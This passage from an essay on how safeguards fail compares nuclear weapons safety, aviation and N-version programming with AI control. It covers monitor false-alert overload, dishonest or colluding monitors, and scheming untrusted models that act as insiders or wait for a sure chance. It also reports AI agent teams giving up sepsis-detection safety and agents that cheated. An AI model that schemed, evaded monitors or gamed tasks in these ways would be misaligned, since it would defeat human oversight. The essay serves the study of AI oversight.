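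The charge of regulatory capture is harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone may help the leader stay ahead. But the proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small competitors.

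CME was an interested party when it recommended halts, a safeguard it already used, but the evidence since then suggests that they do help. Anthropic's interest is a good reason for somebody else to set the length of the wait and check that companies observe it, but it is weak evidence about whether waiting would make AI safer.

AI control assumes that people have time to act after an alert. Faster AI reduces that time. A wait can restore it, but a wait of fixed length delays development proportionally more as AI research speeds up. If a new model takes six months to build and the work cannot start without its predecessor's help, a 90-day wait extends the process to about nine months. If AI cuts the work to one month, the same wait extends it to about four. Companies will therefore have the strongest reason to shorten the wait when reviewers most need the time.

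## US nuclear weapons: when extra safeguards and guards do not help

A company whose reviewers run out of time can hire more of them or add more monitors. The United States has long protected its nuclear weapons in a similar way, with layers of alarms, guards and backup equipment. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan searched formerly classified archives to examine how well this worked. He found what the book's publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as a hidden history of close calls, and in two of them the safeguards created the danger.

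### A bomber that watched a radar

For much of the 1960s, the United States kept up to 12 bombers carrying nuclear weapons in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. Kristensen (2004), in *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, describes another bomber that circled above Thule Air Base in Greenland. Its crew watched a radar meant to give early warning of Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the base was still standing.

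On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on this bomber. The crew abandoned the plane, and six of the seven survived. The plane hit the ice about seven and a half miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs on board. There was no nuclear explosion, but the crash contaminated the area.

The bomber, which carried four nuclear bombs, was near the radar only to watch it. If the plane had crashed into the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded near the base, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the bomber together, and losing the bomber would have seemed to confirm that the base was under attack. The flight protected against a broken communications link, but it also meant that an accident could look like the start of a war.

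The military had accepted this risk because it had conflicting duties always to be able to launch its weapons and never to launch them by mistake. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan concludes that the commanders had been asked to do the impossible.

### The attack of 9 November 1979

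Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Screens at the bomber command and the Pentagon showed the same information. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, but the president was not on board.

The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes former CIA director Robert Gates's memoir on the response in Washington to one such warning. At 3 a.m. an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, and reported that about 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. The aide then called back to say the number was 2,200. The president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. One minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president, the aide phoned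 again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. Nobody could reproduce the fault. NORAD officials had seen that testing on this computer was a problem and asked for a separate one, but there was no money for it.

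Testing is a safeguard, and here it produced the false warning. The three command centres agreed only because they were displaying the same data, so their agreement was not extra evidence. The other warning systems did provide extra evidence, which ended the alarm. NORAD officers later told a senator that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

An AI company can check its monitor by sending harmless test cases through it. This check would have exposed the stalled alarm in Ohio, but it carries a smaller version of the same risk, because staff may act on a test case by mistake or dismiss a real alert as another test.

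Seven months later, a 46-cent computer chip failed and caused more false warnings. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false warning and that people would have to catch it. Sagan thought this was too optimistic, because if the false warnings had come during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test, officials might have launched bombers or done something worse. Journalists also asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start one of their own. Each country's precautions would then look to the other like preparations for an attack, which would link the two warning systems even though they had no physical connection.

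### Three ways extra guards can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to station more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure. An additional component can fail in a way that disables all the others. People may also do less when they expect others to act, and they may take more risks when they feel better protected.

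Sagan illustrates shared failure with jet engines, assuming that 40% of engine failures destroy the whole aircraft, for example by starting a fire. If each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight (unrealistically high, but easy to calculate with) and the plane can fly on any one engine, a plane with one engine is lost on 10% of flights. With two engines the figure falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5% and with four to 15.1%. The risk rises because a third engine adds almost no protection beyond the second, but is one more engine that could destroy the plane. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for its 777.

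A traitor among the guards is the equivalent of the fire. Bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, written by Sagan and the Harvard nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, discusses the case. If each guard has a 1% chance of secretly working for the attackers, the chance that a force includes a traitor is about 5% with five guards and about 18% with twenty.

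But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that larger forces can also cope better with a traitor. If five guards are fighting three attackers, one traitor is a serious problem, but a force of twenty would probably still win. A larger force also has enough people to put two on every critical task. The effect of adding AI monitors depends on how the company combines them. If any monitor can raise an alert on its own, a dishonest monitor cannot block the honest ones' alerts. But if one monitor decides which alerts reach people, it is a single point of failure however many others the company adds.

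Sagan calls the tendency to leave work to others "social shirking". Engineers had mostly ignored it because a machine part does not become less reliable when it has a backup. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn accepted that shirking happens but tried milder assumptions, in which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. If e is the chance that one guard stops an attack and n the number of guards, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

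| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 15% | Each new guard reduces effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Two guards are best and six are useless under Sagan's assumption, while more guards keep helping under the mildest assumption. Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which column is closest to the truth, and that many sites employ large guard forces, which would be odd if six guards were useless. He recommended measuring the effect in mock attacks, which nuclear sites already stage with equipment similar to laser tag.

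Sagan's third concern is overcompensation, in which people take less care because they trust a safeguard. According to research he cites, child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. He explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger similarly, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. The night before the launch, four managers at the booster rockets' manufacturer wanted to postpone because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that the joint they were worried about had a second seal. The cold had made both seals less flexible, and both failed. Other researchers put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's habit of accepting familiar risks.

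An AI company could overcompensate by giving its agents more access because a monitor is watching them. A monitor that stops 90% of harmful actions reduces the harm to a tenth. If the company then lets its agents do ten times as much dangerous work, the harm returns to its earlier level. The company might still consider this worthwhile because it gets ten times the work, but it would be no safer than before it added the monitor.

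Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation. Managers in the model hire guards whenever they feel insecure, but their capacity to supervise guards stays fixed. Eventually more infiltrators get in, security falls, and the managers respond by hiring again. Shirking makes this worse. Overcompensation alone does not reduce security, but it makes the site more vulnerable to infiltrators. The downward spiral depends heavily on the fixed supervisory capacity, so managers could avoid it by expanding supervision along with the guard force. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had exaggerated the drawbacks of backups. Sagan's argument is best read as a warning that extra guards can reduce security, since neither the examples nor the simulation shows how often they do.

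### Three peace activists at Y-12

In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached the building at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee that holds most of the US stock of highly enriched uranium. POGO, a watchdog group, reports in *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* that they stayed, singing and chanting, until a single guard arrived about 20 minutes later. Y-12 had planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

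The alarms went off, but the guards did not respond properly. *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), a report by the US Energy Department's Office of Inspector General, found that one officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another did not notice the intruders on camera. When the activists hammered on the wall, officers assumed they were maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to reach them noticed them only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

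Delayed repairs contributed to the failure. One important camera had been broken for about six months. Y-12 did not classify cameras as critical, so their repairs could wait. Until a camera was fixed, the site sent guards to look when an alarm sounded. A senior security official thought that this workaround, together with frequent false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. Managers received a daily list of faulty equipment but never worked out how the faults combined to affect security. Guards often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it.

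Nobody was in charge of the whole system. One contractor ran the security equipment and another employed the guards. Federal officials believed they could not order repairs as long as a substitute was in place.

Y-12 nevertheless had an excellent reputation. Its high ratings were based on reports that drew on the contractors' own assessments. Two months before the intrusion, a review found that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders. The alarms did detect the activists, but the review had not covered how the guards would respond. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tests only whether its monitor raises alerts and not what happens afterward.

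The activists had few resources and did not resist, so their capability cannot explain the security failure. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether security fails faster as attackers become more capable. But it suggests that when a safeguard fails soon after a company introduces a stronger model, the safeguard may already have been too neglected to stop a weak model.

### A thousand false alerts for nine true ones

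Even a good monitor can raise frequent false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million AI actions a day, of which ten are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so a reviewer who opens an alert has less than a 1% chance of finding a harmful action.

If the company's agents take ten million actions a day instead, the result depends on whether harmful actions multiply too.

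| | 1 million actions, 10 harmful | 10 million actions, 10 harmful | 10 million actions, 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| False alerts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Eight-hour days of review, at five minutes an alert | 10.5 | 104 | 105 |

A company with eleven reviewers would need more than a hundred. If it kept eleven, they could read only about a tenth of the alerts. In the last column, they would find nine of the 100 harmful actions, so the share caught would fall from 90% to 9% even though the monitor was as accurate as before. The decline would be gradual, in proportion to the number of actions, unless reviewers stopped taking alerts seriously.

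Adding a second monitor of the same quality could make the overload worse. Suppose the two monitors make mistakes independently, which is optimistic. If either can raise an alert, then at a million actions a day they catch 9.9 of the ten harmful actions on average but produce about 2,000 false alerts. If both must agree, they produce only about one false alert a day but catch 8.1 harmful actions on average. Requiring agreement would therefore save nearly all the reviewers' time but miss about one more harmful action a day than a single monitor would. Whether that is better depends on how much damage one harmful action can do.

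Doubting an alarm can be sensible. NORAD's officers doubted theirs in 1979 and were right, while the guards at Y-12 treated a real intrusion as routine. The important difference is that the officials in 1979 checked other warning systems within minutes, whereas no one at Y-12 made the quick check available to them, which was to look outside. A company can tolerate far more false alerts if its reviewers can check each one quickly and reliably.

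### AI agents that leave the checking to others

AI agents can know about their colleagues, so they might engage in social shirking, as people do. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose data that made it impossible to meet both goals, and measured which one the agents gave up.

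Teams usually gave up more safety than single agents, but the researchers concluded that there was no clear trend with capability. In the sepsis task, the gap was larger for the more capable models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' software. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five or less for the two weakest. But when the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

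On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they discovered it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, but only 16% on the recommender task, where the result could be due to chance. "Shirking" may also be the wrong word. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the software, so an agent that stays within its assignment may be following instructions, as a company would want in many situations.

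Srinivasan and colleagues found several obvious remedies unreliable: having agents review one another's work, telling every programmer that safety was their personal responsibility, and giving the team a group chat. Teams did best when one programmer was named safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, and the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams were as safe as single agents on the sepsis task. On the recommender task, they came close with every model except one, which still had a gap of 8 points.

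Y-12 adopted a similar remedy when it put the guards under the contractor that already ran the security equipment. But all the agents in these experiments were cooperative. Under AI control's assumptions, an untrusted model might be scheming, and a scheming safety lead would have permission to alter everyone's work. A company would therefore have to give the role to a person or a trusted model, and that lead would need to understand the whole system.

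### A record without a detonation

No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, though there have been many chances for it to happen. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Thirty-two of these incidents were serious accidents.

Optimists see this as evidence that the safeguards work. Knopf traces the optimistic view of nuclear weapons to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who suggested in 1981 that their spread might even be beneficial. In Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war*, Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who found Perrow too pessimistic, attributes the record to simple mechanical devices built on three principles. Isolation uses barriers to keep stray electricity away from the detonator. Incompatibility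 means that only a signal that could not arise by accident can arm the weapon. Inoperability means that a fire or crash disables the weapon before destroying those barriers.

Sagan reads the same history as a series of narrow escapes. In *On the Brink*, a review of Schlosser's book, Sagan concludes that accidents will happen and that no sensible policy requires more than a thousand weapons on a hair trigger.

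The absence of an accidental nuclear explosion cannot settle this dispute, because it fits both Leveson's view and Sagan's. *A Perfect Record*, a study of how the United States assesses the safety of its weapons, notes how hard it is to estimate the risk of something that has never happened. If each of the 32 serious accidents had carried a 2% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been a 52% chance that none of them caused one. At 9% per accident, the chance of no explosion would have been about 5%. The record rules out only a very high risk per accident.

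They also partly discuss different dangers. Leveson's devices stop a bomb from exploding in a plane crash, but they cannot stop a president from responding to a false warning. There is some evidence that the military learned from false warnings. NORAD launched fighters during the one in November 1979 but not during those in June 1980. Commanders responded even faster to Thule, taking the nuclear weapons off the alert flights the next day.

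That decision removed a hazard instead of adding another safeguard against it. Leveson's mechanical barriers have a related advantage, since they raise no false alarms and do not depend on a guard's attention. The nearest equivalent for an AI company is to withhold access that an agent does not need. If an agent cannot reach customer records, it cannot leak them, so nobody has to read a thousand alerts a day to check for leaks.

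## Commercial aviation: more complex and much safer

Commercial aviation is the strongest case against the idea that safeguards become more brittle as systems become more capable. Flying has become far safer over half a century in which traffic, automation and the complexity of aircraft all grew. Commanders could take the nuclear weapons off the Thule flights, but an airline can't remove its main hazard, because its business is carrying people several miles above the ground.

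### Half a century of falling risk

Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, measures the danger of flying by deaths per passenger boarding. According to Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020), he prefers this measure because it is simply the fraction of passengers who died on their journeys. MIT News' *Study* gives the figures up to 2022. The last column applies each rate to five billion passengers, roughly the number who flew in 2025.

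| Period | One death for every | Deaths among five billion passengers at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings | 14,300 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 6,700 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 3,800 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 1,900 |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 630 |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 365 |

The risk fell by about 7% a year, which halves it every decade. Barnett's figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

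The improvement began much earlier. *The United States Air Traffic System* (La Porte, 1988) shows that the distance flown by American airline passengers grew about 257-fold between 1940 and 1986, while airline accidents fell from 4.2 to 0.22 per 100,000 flying hours. Software also took over much of the cockpit work. Large airliners of the 1960s usually carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots, but modern ones need only the pilots.

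In 1929 there were 51 fatal airline accidents, about one for every million miles flown (Downer, 2017, *Book Review*). IATA, the airline trade body, also counted 51 accidents in 2025, but only eight were fatal, in 38.7 million flights (IATA, 2026). If the average flight covers 1,000 miles, the 1929 rate would have produced about 39,000 fatal accidents in 2025.

The United Nations aviation agency, ICAO, uses a narrower definition than IATA and counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024. But deaths rose from 296 to 387, or 78 per billion passengers, because one crash killed 260 people. Without that crash, the rate would have been about 26.

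A single year is therefore a poor guide, but longer averages also suggest that progress has slowed. IATA's measure of fatality risk counts a flight that kills half the people on board as half an accident. In IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), the five-year average of this measure falls from 0.21 per million flights in 2016 to 0.12 in 2019, and is 0.12 again in 2025. Even so, the brittleness claim predicts sudden failure, not a plateau at such a low level.

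### How lessons travel

Barnett credits collision-avoidance equipment, extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators, but the study measured the trend and did not test these explanations. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die as those in the safest group. Airlines in both groups fly many of the same aircraft, so much of the difference probably comes from maintenance, training, airports and regulation. Even the least safe group had only about one death per 2.2 million boardings, a lower rate than the world average for 1988–1997.

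The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is one of the institutions behind aviation's safety record. It investigates crashes but does not regulate airlines, so it can criticize a rule without criticizing its own work. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the NTSB is independent of both the industry and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and publishes its findings in full.

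Many countries do this less well. IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63% of their reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023. Africa had a completion rate of 19% and the highest accident rate. But Russia and its neighbours had the highest completion rate, at 81%, and the second-highest accident rate, so investigations are not enough by themselves.

People can learn from a near miss without anyone dying, if they hear about it. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. As with the valve that stuck at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island, the people who needed the warning worked for a different company.

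The United States then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets crews and controllers report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs it, so reports do not go straight to the FAA, which can punish the people who write them. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintended violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

A hypothetical example shows why near-miss reports are useful. Suppose a confusing instruction puts one flight in 100,000 in danger, and one in 50 of those flights crashes. That is one crash per five million flights, with 49 near misses for each crash. Even if only a tenth of the crews report their near misses, investigators get about five warnings per crash. Because crews choose what to report, the number of reports is a poor measure of how common a mistake is, but a good description of the mistake can be enough to fix the instruction.

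### Targets that nobody can test

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer has to show regulators that dangerous failures are sufficiently unlikely. For a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft, the usual limit is about one per billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm a rate that low by flying, because a thousand airliners each flying 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to complete a billion hours.

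Engineers therefore calculate how often two systems will fail together. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if only 1% of failures disable both systems at once, both will fail about once in ten million hours, a hundred times too often. The calculation is reliable only if the engineers know what the two systems share.

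John Downer, who studies the sociology of technology, calls the pursuit of ever lower failure rates a "march of nines". The MIT Press Reader's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* explains that each tenfold improvement requires engineers to allow for circumstances ten times as rare, which makes them more likely to overlook something important.

Airliners are safe despite this, partly because engineers change them slowly. When a new model closely resembles the last one, millions of past flights have already exposed many of the conditions that engineers didn't think to analyze. Pilots also rehearse emergencies in simulators, which the Ohio grid operators of 2003 had never done.

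Political support also helped make flying safer. La Porte points out that members of Congress fly constantly between Washington and their home states, so they see for themselves how well the air traffic system works. A senator's death in a 1935 crash sped up the system's modernisation. Through 1980, Congress never gave the FAA less than it requested for air traffic control.

### Organisations that rarely fail

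The study of high-reliability organisations began in the mid-1980s at the University of California, Berkeley. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin started the project, and Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

Aircraft carriers puzzled Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts most. Air traffic control and electrical utilities relied on long training and stable teams, but they found that the US Navy did well with young, inexperienced crews. About half a carrier's officers left each year, and the ship had to rebuild its working routines roughly every eighteen months.

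The researchers looked for an explanation in how people worked. Weick and colleagues described five habits: staff worry about failure even when things are going well, distrust simple explanations, watch the actual work closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most make the decision. Aircraft carriers also duplicate important checks. For example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and an officer supervises them.

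Perrow thought that no organisation could combine central control with local freedom. As a counterexample, La Porte and Paula Consolini observed that an aircraft carrier has a strict chain of command, yet even the lowest-ranking sailor may abort a landing. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, points out that the sailor only has authority to abort. Aborting is nearly always safe because there is little other traffic around a carrier. At a busy airport, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

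An AI company could likewise let any reviewer pause an agent but require more than one to approve its work. That would be safe if a pause left everything else in order. But pausing an agent that had moved only half of a customer's records to a new system could cause harm, and a reviewer who saw only one part of the work might not realize this.

The Berkeley group chose organisations with good safety records and then described their habits, so the organisations may have been safe for other reasons. Leveson and colleagues suggest several. The organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge of their work and used technology that changed slowly, and many of them existed largely to keep people safe. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather with little harm, while a company that sells products usually loses money when it delays. *High Reliability Organizations in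 a Changing World* reports a gap between the theory and practice even in air traffic control, one of the group's original examples.

### Is aviation tightly coupled?

Perrow put aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, where he thought accidents were inevitable. Leveson and colleagues object that his theory would predict a high accident rate for aircraft. They add that mining, which he considered less risky in these respects, has historically been very dangerous.

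Perrow's followers can reply that aviation is less tightly coupled than it looks. In 1988 even La Porte described air traffic as less tightly coupled than railways, power grids or telephone networks, because pilots have more autonomy than train drivers. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and limit what passes between them, and at high altitude they keep aircraft five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

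Those distances give controllers time. An aircraft flying half a mile a minute faster than the one ahead takes ten minutes to close a five-mile gap. Two aircraft flying towards each other at seven miles a minute each would close it in about 21 seconds, so controllers keep them at different heights. Airliners also cruise at about the same speed as in the 1960s, whereas stock market trading has become thousands of times faster.

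The reply saves Perrow's theory, but if his followers call every safe system loosely coupled after seeing its record, no record could count against the theory. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged the coupling of some systems partly from how often they failed. Researchers could avoid this by measuring coupling before they look at accident records, as Wolf tried to do with refineries.

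Whether aviation is tightly or loosely coupled hardly matters for AI. If it is tightly coupled, people have made a tightly coupled system very safe. If it is loosely coupled, that is because engineers and controllers chose to build slack into it, and Leveson and colleagues argue that designers usually have such a choice. The slack costs money. Air traffic control changed so little in 30 years that it limited how many aircraft the system could handle, and airlines constantly press to fly closer to the minimum distances between aircraft.

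### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high.

Barkett and colleagues trace the fault to competition. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to put larger engines on the 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. If regulators accepted the MAX as a version of the existing 737, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

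MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing later gave it more authority over the aircraft but let it rely on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Each change was assessed as acceptable. One sensor may be enough for a system that can move the nose only slightly, but a system that can force the aircraft into a dive certainly needs a second to check the first.

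Outside checks had also weakened. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the FAA, and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but their written report omitted important details. After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

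Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, which stayed grounded in the United States for about twenty months. The revised software compares two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overpower it. Pilots now train for the system in a simulator, and Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers. These changes dealt with MCAS, but Boeing had other problems. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place.

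Both crashes fall within the safest period in Barnett's table. The excellent average for all aircraft did not guarantee that a new one was safe, just as an AI company's years without a serious incident provide little evidence about a model released last week. The repair was possible partly because airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX stayed on the ground. An AI company could likewise withdraw a new model for repair if it kept the previous one ready to use, but this would be much harder if its staff could no longer work without the new one.

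### How much of this AI developers can copy

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that the practices behind jetliner safety transfer to other industries much less readily than people believe, according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book. Aviation had a steady supply of failures it could survive, designs that changed slowly, outside investigators and, for the most part, no adversary within the aircraft's own systems. AI developers have these advantages to very different degrees.

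AI companies have plenty of small failures to learn from. Vaid's agents cheated thousands of times without hurting anyone, and Vaid could repeat the same situation while changing one detail, which crash investigators can't do with a real flight. Severe failures are harder to learn from, because if a scheming model waits until it expects to succeed, there may be no near misses to report. Companies also have to share what they find, and Barkett and colleagues worry that safety researchers' concerns may not reach even the people at their own company who decide on a release.

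AI most clearly lacks stable designs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and software. Aviation accident investigations routinely take more than a year, in which time a company that releases a model every four months would release three more. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when the MAX was certified, whereas none of the leading AI companies is much more than a decade old.

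Some lessons would still apply after a company changes models, though. For example, a finding that alerts reach reviewers too late is about the software around the model, which the company can keep when it replaces the model. The more a company's safety depends on such stable parts, the more it can learn from earlier failures.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies is limited, and Brundage and colleagues find it less rigorous than the scrutiny of consumer products or food supplies. They define four levels of audit and recommend the lowest as a starting point for the industry, since it matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies' control over their own safety tests with Boeing's role in certifying the MAX, and are among those calling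 for an independent body to investigate AI incidents. Unlike stable designs, outside scrutiny is something governments and companies could provide without slowing research much.

Aviation's opponents have mostly been outside the aircraft. Its safety record includes hijackings and bombings, so a lack of attacks can't simply explain it. Attackers are still active. According to IATA, reports of jammed satellite navigation rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of false navigation signals rose by 193%. Airlines have kept flying safely because their aircraft have other ways to navigate.

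An insider is more dangerous than an outside attacker. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the airliner, killing all 150 people on board. The cockpit door that kept the captain out had been strengthened to stop hijackers. AI control assumes that the untrusted model may be an insider of this kind, with many copies working at once. Aviation's safety record provides little evidence that safeguards would stop such a model, because very few pilots have tried to crash their aircraft.

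The pace of learning may matter even more. If an AI company's agents take twice as many actions each year, the harm per action has to halve each year to keep the total from rising. Aviation took about a decade to halve its risk, and its traffic grew far more slowly. It grew more complex without becoming brittle because investigators, crews and engineers usually had time to correct one generation of aircraft before they depended on the next. An AI company can learn faster, since it can rerun a failure in minutes and change every copy of a model overnight. But it also has to decide how much new authority to give its agents before it understands the last failure, and Boeing's engineers got that decision wrong even with five decades of experience.

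## Programs and language models that make the same mistakes

Aircraft engineers can multiply two small failure rates only if the two systems fail independently. Two pumps in different parts of an aircraft may well wear out at different times. Software fails because of mistakes in writing it rather than wear, so two programs fail independently only if their authors make unrelated mistakes.

By the 1980s, some engineers were using N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if the two disagreed for long enough.

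### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed its own set of 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program.

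Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

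The mistakes help to explain this. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. In a questionnaire, the students gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were hardest.

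Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also considered whether testing might catch the unusual mistakes that individuals make but leave the misconceptions that many people share. If so, more testing would make failures rarer but the remaining ones more alike.

The result angered some supporters of N-version programming. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original paper had concluded that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless.

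Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several diverse versions of a program were still more reliable than one good version, and cheaper in the long run. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. These positions are compatible, because an engineer may have good reason to prefer three versions to one and still be unable to say how much safer they are.

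### The experiment repeated with AI agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. It tested 23 models in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

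Most of the shared failures occurred when programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary when the points lie nearly in a line. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

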